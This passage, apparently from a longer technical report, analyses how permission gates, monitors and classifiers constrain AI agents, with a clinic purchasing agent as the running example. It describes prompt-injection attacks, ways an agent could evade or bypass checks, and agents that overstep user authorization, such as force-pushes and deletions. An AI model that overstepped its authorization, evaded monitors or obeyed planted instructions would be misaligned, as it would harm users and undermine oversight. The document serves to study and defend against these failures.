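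The theorem doesn't apply to criteria about a script's form, since a program can always check whether a script contains the word "delete". Even under the criteria it does cover, some scripts are easy to judge. A script that places one order for $1,200 and stops, for example, clearly stays under the cap. If scripts may run only for a limited time, a checker can also answer the question by running each one in a sandbox for that long. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

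The theorem also doesn't show how often a check will fail. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, but running it for 128 steps missed none of any length. Agents don't write random programs, though, and an agent trying to evade the check could easily delay the violation until after step 128.

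Plans A to D are hard to classify, but not because of Rice's theorem, since a program can easily add up a few purchase orders.

### Watching a plan while it runs

The clinic could let the script start, check each order, and stop the script just before it breaks a limit. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that if a monitor observes only the steps taken so far, and can only stop the program, it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens, where the violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. The monitor is limited to these properties because it has to stop a run on the basis of the steps so far, so those steps must already be unacceptable whatever would have come next.

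A monitor can enforce "send no message after reading a file". It changes state when the program first reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send anything. But a monitor can't enforce "a customer who has paid will receive the service". The seller may do nothing for a week and still deliver on the eighth day, so no particular step violates the rule, and stopping the seller wouldn't produce the service.

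*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to AI agents that use tools. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient with a running total and a trusted clock. The clinic's 30-day cap works similarly, but the monitor has to remember the date of each order. If the cap applied to calendar months instead, plan B could pass with one order on the last day of January and the other on 1 February.

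Suppose the manager wants the agent to report every substitute it buys. A monitor can't enforce this rule if the report may come later. A 24-hour deadline defines when the rule is broken, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time, so the deadline may pass even if the monitor stops the agent. The manager can instead require the agent to send the report before buying the substitute. This is a safety property, which the monitor can enforce by blocking the purchase until the report has gone out.

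Even then, the monitor has to recognise the action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. Similarly, a rule about typed commands misses an agent that gets the same result by editing a file. The monitor also needs the relevant facts, such as the current recall notices.

### How users write allow-rules

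Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users can avoid these prompts by writing allow-rules, which pre-approve every command that matches a pattern. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes the user's files.

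Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise about half did.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Frequent interruptions are a better explanation than ignorance, since people who work at an AI company presumably know what Python can do. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of those. The user would have stopped work about a hundred times for each action the reviewer blocked.

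A narrow rule does little to reduce these interruptions. If the user allows one exact command, the agent soon writes a slightly different script and the prompt comes back. Allowing everything that begins with "python" stops the prompts for good. The user benefits at once, while any accident would come later and may damage a colleague's data. Stricter defaults can therefore lead users to grant broader permissions. Some users give up on rules altogether, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

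Both companies published these figures while promoting a model that replaces the prompts, so they had a reason to emphasize how badly prompts and hand-written rules work. The figures also count settings rather than accidents, and a broad Python rule may do little harm on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable.

The clinic's manager faces the same pressure. If the $8,000 cap keeps blocking glove orders in flu season, the manager can approve each order or raise the cap once to $20,000. Raising the cap is less work, and it lets plan B through even in a month with $10,000 of other spending. Company founders once had a similar reason to write longer and longer objects clauses, which list what a company may do.

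Anthropic responded by making Claude Code's auto mode set aside any broad allow-rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code. A classifier model examines those commands instead. Claude Code still applies narrower rules before the classifier runs.

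## Permissions that a machine enforces

An allow-rule for commands determines only whether the user sees a prompt. The command can then do only what the machine's access limits permit. If the clinic's purchasing agent has no login for the payroll system, it can't change anyone's salary, however badly its plan goes wrong. The machine checks each action as the agent attempts it and blocks any that fall outside the limits.

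Engineers can put the limits in several places. A sandbox limits a whole program, for example to certain files and network addresses. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program that holds a capability for the stock list can use it to open only that list, and can pass a weaker version to a helper. OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask whether an app may access your account, gives the app a token with one or more scopes, such as permission to read files or send email. A tool-call policy is usually more specific, because it covers both the tool an agent calls and the values it supplies.

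These limits matter most when someone has tricked the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads it may obey. The limits still hold if the agent has no way around them. But an agent that has the clinic's card number in its notes could bypass a restricted payment tool by typing the number into a vendor's website.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

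*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-call policy that adapts to what the agent learns. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values the agent passes to it. For the clinic, a rule could allow the ordering tool only if the vendor is on the list and the total is at most $5,000. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

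A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. When a tool later returns new information, the model may propose a change. Progent then compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can check whether one set of logical conditions implies another. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. If $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, the new policy $P'$ is a narrowing of the old policy $P$, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds.

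In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
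3. The agent learns that the Slack account is called "alice". The model restricts posting to that recipient, which is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
4. The agent reads the recent emails. One contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the agent tries to obey. No rule allows it to send email, so the call fails.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

The planted instruction might also fool the model that drafts the policy. The model would then propose permission to send email, and the solver would detect an expansion. But the solver would also have detected one in step 2, when the agent had a good reason for it. Both requests come from the text of an email, and the approver can tell them apart only by reviewing each against what the user wants.

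Shi and colleagues tested Progent with gpt-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked no changes, and the low attack success rates reflect how well the model drafted the rules. On AgentDojo, the first policy, with no later changes, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When the experimenters reviewed the policies as a security-conscious user would, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a real approver might rarely be interrupted.

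The results don't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If text on a vendor's web page leads the clinic's agent to choose an overpriced but permitted brand of gloves, the order breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's purpose and removed two of them from the AgentDojo tests.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Some harms take more than one action. Suppose the clinic's agent is allowed to read the appointment book, to estimate how many gloves the clinic will need next week, and is also allowed to email vendors. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an agent that uses both can send patients' names to a glove company. A rule applied to each call separately may allow both steps.

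Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes forbidden combinations part of the permission itself. A scope is $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted resources, $A$ the permitted types of action and $D$ the permitted classes of data, such as public or confidential. $X$ is a set of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When an agent delegates work to a helper, the system works out the helper's scope from the agent's own scope and a scope set for the helper's role. For resources and forbidden pairs, the rules are:

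$$R_{\text{helper}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad\qquad X_{\text{helper}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

Actions and data follow the same rule as resources. Delegation can never add a permission or remove a prohibition, because the helper gets only what both scopes permit and inherits every pair that either scope forbids.

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent delegates part of an order to a helper:

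| | Purchasing agent | Helper's role | Helper's scope for this job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | Stock list, appointment book, vendor sites | Stock list, vendor sites, price-comparison sites | Stock list, vendor sites |
| Actions | Read stock, read appointments, email vendors, place orders | Read stock, email vendors, place orders | Read stock, email vendors, place orders |
| Data | Public, internal, patient | Public, internal | Public, internal |
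| Forbidden pairs | Read appointments + email vendors | Email vendors + place orders | Both pairs |

The helper may ask vendors for prices or place the order, but it can't do both in the same session. The pair it inherits from the purchasing agent matters even though the helper can't access the appointment book, because Muruaga's system keeps one history for the whole session. If the purchasing agent has already read the appointments, it could have included patients' names in its instructions to the helper, and the inherited pair stops the helper from emailing them to a vendor. The pair also blocks harmless requests for prices in that session, and these blocks are false rejections.

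The scope contains no amounts, so it can't express the $5,000 limit. Muruaga leaves checks on the details of a single call to other mechanisms, and the clinic could use a tool-call policy for those checks.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome, on two main conditions. The system must admit actions one at a time, and the list $X$ must include, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair that the outcome requires. In 544 data-theft cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, a complete list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. The attacks in a benchmark are already known, whereas a clinic would have to anticipate the dangerous combinations.

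Checking pairs also misses longer sequences. An agent might read a confidential file, copy it into an ordinary document and send that document to a colleague. Muruaga's software catches this with a rule about all three steps in order. It doesn't catch an agent that reads the file in one session and sends it in the next, because each session starts with an empty history.

In another test, on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. With the defence, no attempt to steal data succeeded, but 12.1% of attempts to tamper with things such as calendars and scheduled payments did, down from 90.5% without it. Of the 18 attacks of all kinds that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. A system that checks only the type of action can't distinguish a false calendar entry from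 a real one, because both are writes.

The protection reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for high-impact actions. When Muruaga ran an earlier version of Progent with handwritten rules, neither system let an attack through, and both completed similar shares of the banking and office tasks. All of this evidence comes from synthetic benchmarks, not from agents working in an organisation.

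### What a shopper signs in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies machine-checked limits to purchases. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the finished purchase, while a user who won't be present signs two documents in advance. An open Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy, and an open Payment Mandate limits how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key so no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends making them expire as soon as the task allows.

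When the agent has assembled a purchase, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs a closed version of each mandate for that cart. Other parties then check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones. The merchant checks the cart, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment, as does the payment network if one is involved. All of them must use deterministic code for these checks, even if they use language models elsewhere.

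AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints: a list of allowed merchants and a list of items with their product IDs and quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight, which cover the range for a single payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the payees, the payment methods, the firms that may initiate a payment, the dates, and a link to a particular Checkout Mandate.

Suppose the clinic signs mandates for the usual gloves from its listed vendors, with at most $5,000 per payment and $8,000 in total. Its four plans would fare as follows:

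- Plan A, the usual gloves for $1,200, passes if the cart contains exactly the quantity in the mandate. The item list has no way to express "as many boxes as we need".
- Plan B, two orders of $4,500, fails at the second payment, because the total would reach $9,000. This works only if both orders use the same Payment Mandate, since each mandate has its own running total.
- Plans C and D get the same results as under the clinic's own test of product codes: the latex gloves fail and the recalled gloves pass.

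Developers can add constraints to AP2, but they must specify a data format and a testing algorithm for each one. "Not under recall" could be a constraint if the merchant's software could query a recall register. Someone would first have to replace phrases like "routine" or "suitable for our patients" with a list or a number.

The product ID test also relies on the merchant, which usually assigns the IDs and checks its own sale against them. If the merchant ships different gloves under the old ID, every signature is still valid.

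The limits would be of little use if the agent could switch to an ordinary checkout whenever a mandate blocked a purchase. *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping, forbids this once both sides have agreed to use mandates. But an agent with a card number could still buy from a shop that doesn't use them.

Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which turns a user's authorization into signed evidence that merchants and card issuers can check without relying on one company's logs. The companies have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, presents the two as complementary. The evidence could show which limits the clinic signed and whether an order stayed within them. It can't show that an order broke a limit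 the clinic never wrote down, and who is liable for such an order is a legal question.

### Scopes and tasks

An OAuth scope such as "files.read" gives an agent access to files but does not specify what the access is for. The same token works whether the agent opens the stock list to order gloves or opens staff medical records because it is following instructions on a web page.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes won't limit an agent to what its user approved. A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but a user who tells an agent to pay $100 hasn't agreed to $499. Covering every combination of amount and recipient would take an unmanageable number of scopes. Some amounts also aren't known until the agent starts work, as when a user asks it to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

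An alternative, first released in March 2026 as PAuth, authorizes a task instead of a tool. The user signs a description of the task, and every server involved receives it. On each server, a language model translates the description into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then works out from that program exactly which calls the server should expect. The server doesn't run the program or rely on the agent's account of the task.

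For example, the clinic's manager could sign an instruction to bring the stock of one product up to 40 boxes by ordering from one vendor. The vendor's server would calculate the expected order as 40 minus the number in stock, which the clinic's stock system reports and signs so that the agent can't alter it. If the system reports 28 boxes, an order for 12 goes through, but the server refers an order for 13 to the manager.

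Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth blocked all 634 calls, which in this system means it asked the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without asking when they had their original wording, and all 100 after Sharma and colleagues rewrote the unclear ones.

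Rewriting the tasks took some of the same judgment as a membership check. One original task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and the revised version named two. Whoever made that change decided which channels were necessary, much as the clinic's agent decides which supplies are routine. PAuth allows an agent to propose the clearer wording, but the user has to confirm it.

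PAuth avoids broad scopes, but it gives up the pre-approved class, because each authorization covers one task and ends with it. The clinic's template covers orders that nobody has described yet, and a server can't calculate an expected order from the word "routine". It would probably have to prompt the manager each time. To avoid those prompts, the manager would have to sign a specific instruction for every order, and PAuth's security depends on users reading each task carefully before they submit it. The vendor also sees the instruction, because its server needs it to check the order.

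### Who writes the policy

A machine can enforce a limit only after someone has written it, and in most of these systems a language model helps write it.

| System | Who drafts the limits | Who approves them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | A language model, from the user's request | Nobody has to approve the first policy; expansions go to a person or follow a preset rule |
| Muruaga's scopes | Security staff, who list the forbidden combinations; whoever starts a session declares its purpose | The same people |
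| AP2 | The shopping agent | The user, on a screen that no language model controls |
| PAuth | A language model on each server | The user approves the task, but not the rules that the server derives from it |

In Progent's automatic mode, the model that drafts the policy is in effect the classifier. Suppose the manager asks for routine supplies and the model writes a rule that allows three product codes. Progent's software later checks orders against those codes, but the model already decided what counted as "routine" when it chose them. Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions can't expand without approval, but this doesn't help if the first policy was too broad.

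There are still good reasons to have the model write a rule instead of judging each order. The model writes the first policy before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The manager can read the three product codes and remove one, and the rule then applies the same way to every order. But the model has to choose the codes before it knows which gloves will be out of stock, so an unexpected shortage leads to a refusal or a request to expand the policy.

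Sharma and colleagues argue that an error in drafting a PAuth rule will usually lead to an unnecessary question rather than a wrongly allowed call, because the server blocks every call that no rule allows. An attacker's call would have to match the mistaken rule by coincidence. The argument is convincing for attacks, but less so for honest misunderstandings. If the agent and the server's model misread an instruction in the same way, the agent will make the call that the mistaken rule allows. Two of the researchers inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but they had designed PAuth for unambiguous tasks, where such misreadings are least likely.

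With AP2, the shopping agent also drafts its own limits. If the manager asks for gloves and the agent includes latex ones among the acceptable items, plan C passes every test. The manager's signature is the only safeguard, and a manager who has to look through forty products may well sign without noticing the latex gloves.

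## Membership by meaning: a model judges purpose, effect and consent

The clinic could keep the word "routine" in its template and have a language model decide whether each purchase counts. The model would apply a semantic criterion, which tests what a plan means or does, such as its purpose, effect, or whether the user consented to it. Unlike a list of product codes, a model can work out that a glove's colour doesn't matter but whether it contains latex might.

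Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review already rely on a model in this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every subscription plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates, and outside researchers have tested auto mode.

### Effect, extent and consent

In a semantic check, a model judges what an action does, how much it affects, and whether the user's words cover it. Each of the clinic's three doubtful plans depends on a different judgment. For Plan D, it is what the order does, because it would bring recalled, unsafe gloves into the clinic. For Plan B, it is the amount at stake, which is $4,500, or $9,000 if the model counts the two orders together. For Plan C, it is whether "reorder routine supplies" covers a latex substitute.

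An action's effect often depends on facts outside its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code, because each project defines "clean" differently. A model that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives the approving model a report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model blocks the command. It was tested on pairs of tasks that had the same request and command but in which only one version did damage. The model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The share of damaging tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The method doesn't extend to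 purchases, because restoring the sandbox doesn't cancel an order that has reached the vendor.

The size of an action's effect depends on whether someone can undo it and whether it affects anyone besides the user. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these two properties to weight the unnecessary actions that a safeguard would let through. A reversible read or draft that concerns only the user counts 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else counts 3. An irreversible action counts 9 if it concerns only the user and 27 if it affects someone else or involves money. On this scale, a glove order would go from 3 to 27 when the vendor's cancellation period ended. The weights are a convention, and a clinic more concerned about allergies than refunds might choose others.

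*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the judgment about consent by keeping each action identical and changing only the evidence that someone had permitted it. For example, a refund is lawful while a delegation is active but not after it is revoked. Of the eight safeguards tested, two judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, so a safeguard that can spot dangerous content can't necessarily spot missing consent. The two perfect scores fit Pochampally's finding that models do very well when they have explicit written rules. Each test case included the policy and the evidence of permission, but users seldom provide either.

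Some consent is implicit. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lets an agent mark an email as read without an instruction if it also replied to, forwarded or otherwise dealt with the message, but counts every calendar change as unauthorized unless the task explicitly called for it. These rules are sensible, but a user who types "deal with my inbox" hasn't specified them, so the classifier has to decide which actions the request covers.

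Even clear consent may not be enough. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, treats consent as one of several conditions an action may have to meet, along with the requester's entitlement, the purpose and a policy that is still valid.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do commands that match a user's narrow allow-rules.
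2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier model. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The first two tiers use formal criteria, and only the third uses semantic ones. The classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word decision on whether to block an action and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons through it and makes the final decision.

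Most actions clear the first stage, so the classifier gives no reasons for most of the plans it admits. When it blocks an action, it names the rule the action matched, which the user can look up and dispute. An auditor who wanted to know why it allowed an action would usually find only the one-word answer. The clinic's "approved" log entries also leave the review unrecorded, but on a much smaller scale.

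Under its instructions, which are written in ordinary prose, the classifier must judge the real effect of an action, whatever its wording, and then apply more than twenty block rules. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things outside the user's trusted environment, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. There are a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. The classifier also considers what the user asked for, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

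Anthropic's examples show how strict the classifier is meant to be. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, which doesn't authorize the agent to fix anything.

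Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 ranks the rules by priority. "Hard" rules block an action whatever the user says. "Soft" rules block an action unless a listed exception applies or the user's explicit intent overrides them. Intent counts as explicit only if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

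Organisations can add their own rules, and Anthropic recommends writing them as if describing the infrastructure to a new engineer. A clinic could write a similar page for its purchasing agent, covering what the clinic normally buys, for whom, and which substitutes need a nurse's opinion. That page would be a much better template than the manager's one sentence, though a model would still have to interpret it.

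### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | False rejections, 10,000 ordinary actions | False admissions, 52 overeager actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

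The 17% is about 9 actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to recognize too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), which doesn't mention force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

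This kind of error is hard to remove because the user did say something relevant. If the clinic's manager writes "make sure we don't run out of gloves this week", the message supports buying latex gloves when nitrile is out of stock, but it leaves open whether the manager would accept latex. The classifier has to decide whether the message covers a case the manager may not have had in mind.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

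Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them exceed its authority. At the March rates, the classifier lets through 17% of those 10, or about 2, and blocks the other 8. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 authorized actions, or about 40. About five in six of its 48 blocks are therefore mistakes, even though it passes 99.6% of authorized actions, because authorized actions greatly outnumber unauthorized ones.

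The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 of the 10,000 actions exceed the agent's authority. If 100 did, the classifier would admit 17 of them, and about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. Few organisations know how often their own agents exceed their authority.

A user who finds that five out of six blocks are wrong may start overriding them by habit, as people click through permission prompts. Auto mode reduces this risk by telling the agent why each action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way without involving the user.

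In the same example, the first stage alone would admit an average of 0.7 unauthorized actions instead of 1.7, but it would block about 850 ordinary actions instead of 40. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 810 false rejections and causes one more false admission. If a false rejection costs 10 cents of computing time while the agent tries something else, the second stage is worthwhile only if an unauthorized action does less than about $80 of damage on average. If a false rejection costs $2 of a developer's time, that limit rises to about $1,600. The higher figure is probably more realistic, since 850 blocks would soon trigger the rule that returns a session to manual approval.

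An organisation could instead add a second classifier that checks whatever the first one approves. Jing and colleagues simulated this on 1,215 access requests. The second classifier refused the one request that the first had wrongly approved, but it also refused 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

Counting blocks can also make a classifier look better than it is. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a structured explanation along with its decision, it failed to give a usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure stopped the action, so a count of prevented harms would have included cases the model never decided. Claude Code also denies an action when the classifier returns no verdict, but leaves these cases out of its list of recent denials.

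### AmPermBench: requests that are ambiguous on purpose

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. The 128 prompts in their benchmark, AmPermBench, combine four kinds of maintenance work with four levels of vagueness, four levels of breadth (how many things the request might cover) and two levels of risk. In one prompt, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer that also runs similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. A fixed policy uses the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system to determine which jobs the request covers.

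The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | False admissions | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 that never reached it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The 93 actions in the last row, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files that auto mode allows without classification. It allows them based on location, a formal criterion, because edits inside the project are normally harmless and easy to reverse. The criterion worked as designed, but that reason did not apply to some of the files in AmPermBench. They held the records of a running system, so editing a file amounted to deleting the thing it described. Tasks that involved cleaning up stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 false admissions. Without them, the overall rate would be 64%.

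The 70.3% is more informative about semantic judgment, because the classifier examined those actions and let them through. One likely cause is that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, which auto mode withholds to protect it from planted instructions. It could tell that the agent was about to cancel a job but not find out whose job it was. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it for the sake of security.

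The results also suggest that the classifier responded more to the stakes than to the user's consent. When the request concerned a high-impact part of the system, false rejections rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while false admissions fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. A classifier that could tell which targets the user had authorized would have made fewer errors of both kinds. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

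Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. AmPermBench places authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and more than half of the agent's actions were unauthorized, which would be extraordinary in normal work. The study used one agent model, four artificial kinds of task and one run per prompt. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The result still matters because a false admission rate depends on the requests as well as the classifier. An organisation can expect something closer to Anthropic's figure if its staff give precise instructions, but has more reason to worry about AmPermBench's if they write "sort out whatever's running low".

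### What has changed since

Auto mode has changed a good deal since those tests, so both sets of figures describe an earlier version. By August, Anthropic had introduced hard rules against sending data outside the organisation. The classifier also now receives facts that help it judge what an action does and how much it affects. Before the agent sends code to a shared project, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier gets a summary of what would be lost.

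Anthropic made some of these changes after a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic never received, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for well-meaning agents that go too far.

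Some rules have also become looser. In March, the default rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. According to the October documentation, the agent can do this by default in the repository where it is working, though the classifier still checks the content. Users who keep the built-in rules receive such updates automatically, so someone who turned on auto mode in March may by October have pre-approved actions they never considered.

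### Auto-review

Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model considers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as network access or edits outside the permitted folders. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives command results and the agent's visible messages. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It can therefore find out more easily who owns a job, but it has to read text that an attacker may have planted.

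Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox on OpenAI's own traffic and, in a separate test, denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Users had approved all of the real requests, but users approve almost everything, so Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 83% of the overeager actions in its test, but that doesn't show Auto-review is better, because Anthropic collected real cases and OpenAI generated its own.

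A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Consent is much easier to judge because the user has named the action, but the user is again reviewing actions one at a time.

### Are people any better?

The alternative to a model with a 17% false admission rate is often a tired person who clicks "approve". To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

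The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those.

There are several reasons to treat the study's results with caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to anything the tester had asked for, so the study tested recognising danger rather than judging consent. Auto mode is known to be weak at judging consent, and a developer who remembers what they meant has a natural advantage there. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so it can't show whether auto mode or the testers refused more harmless ones. Anthropic published the study in the post announcing that auto mode would become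 the default.

Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Developers working on their own code would still miss nearly half of the dangerous commands if they caught four times as many as the testers did. The decline over a session is also consistent with the fatigue that led users to write broad allow-rules.

Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

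Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and most prompts concern harmless commands that deserve approval. But the difference suggests that human attention is more useful on plans than on single actions. The clinic's manager could read one purchasing plan a month and leave the separate orders to a classifier. The manager would then see both halves of plan B together and could decide about latex before the nitrile gloves ran out.

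## Open texture: plans nobody foresaw when the class was approved

The clinic's manager can settle the question of latex gloves in a monthly plan only if somebody thinks of it in time. Sooner or later the agent will propose a plan that nobody foresaw, and the template's wording may not determine whether it falls within the approved class. Philosophers call this possibility open texture.

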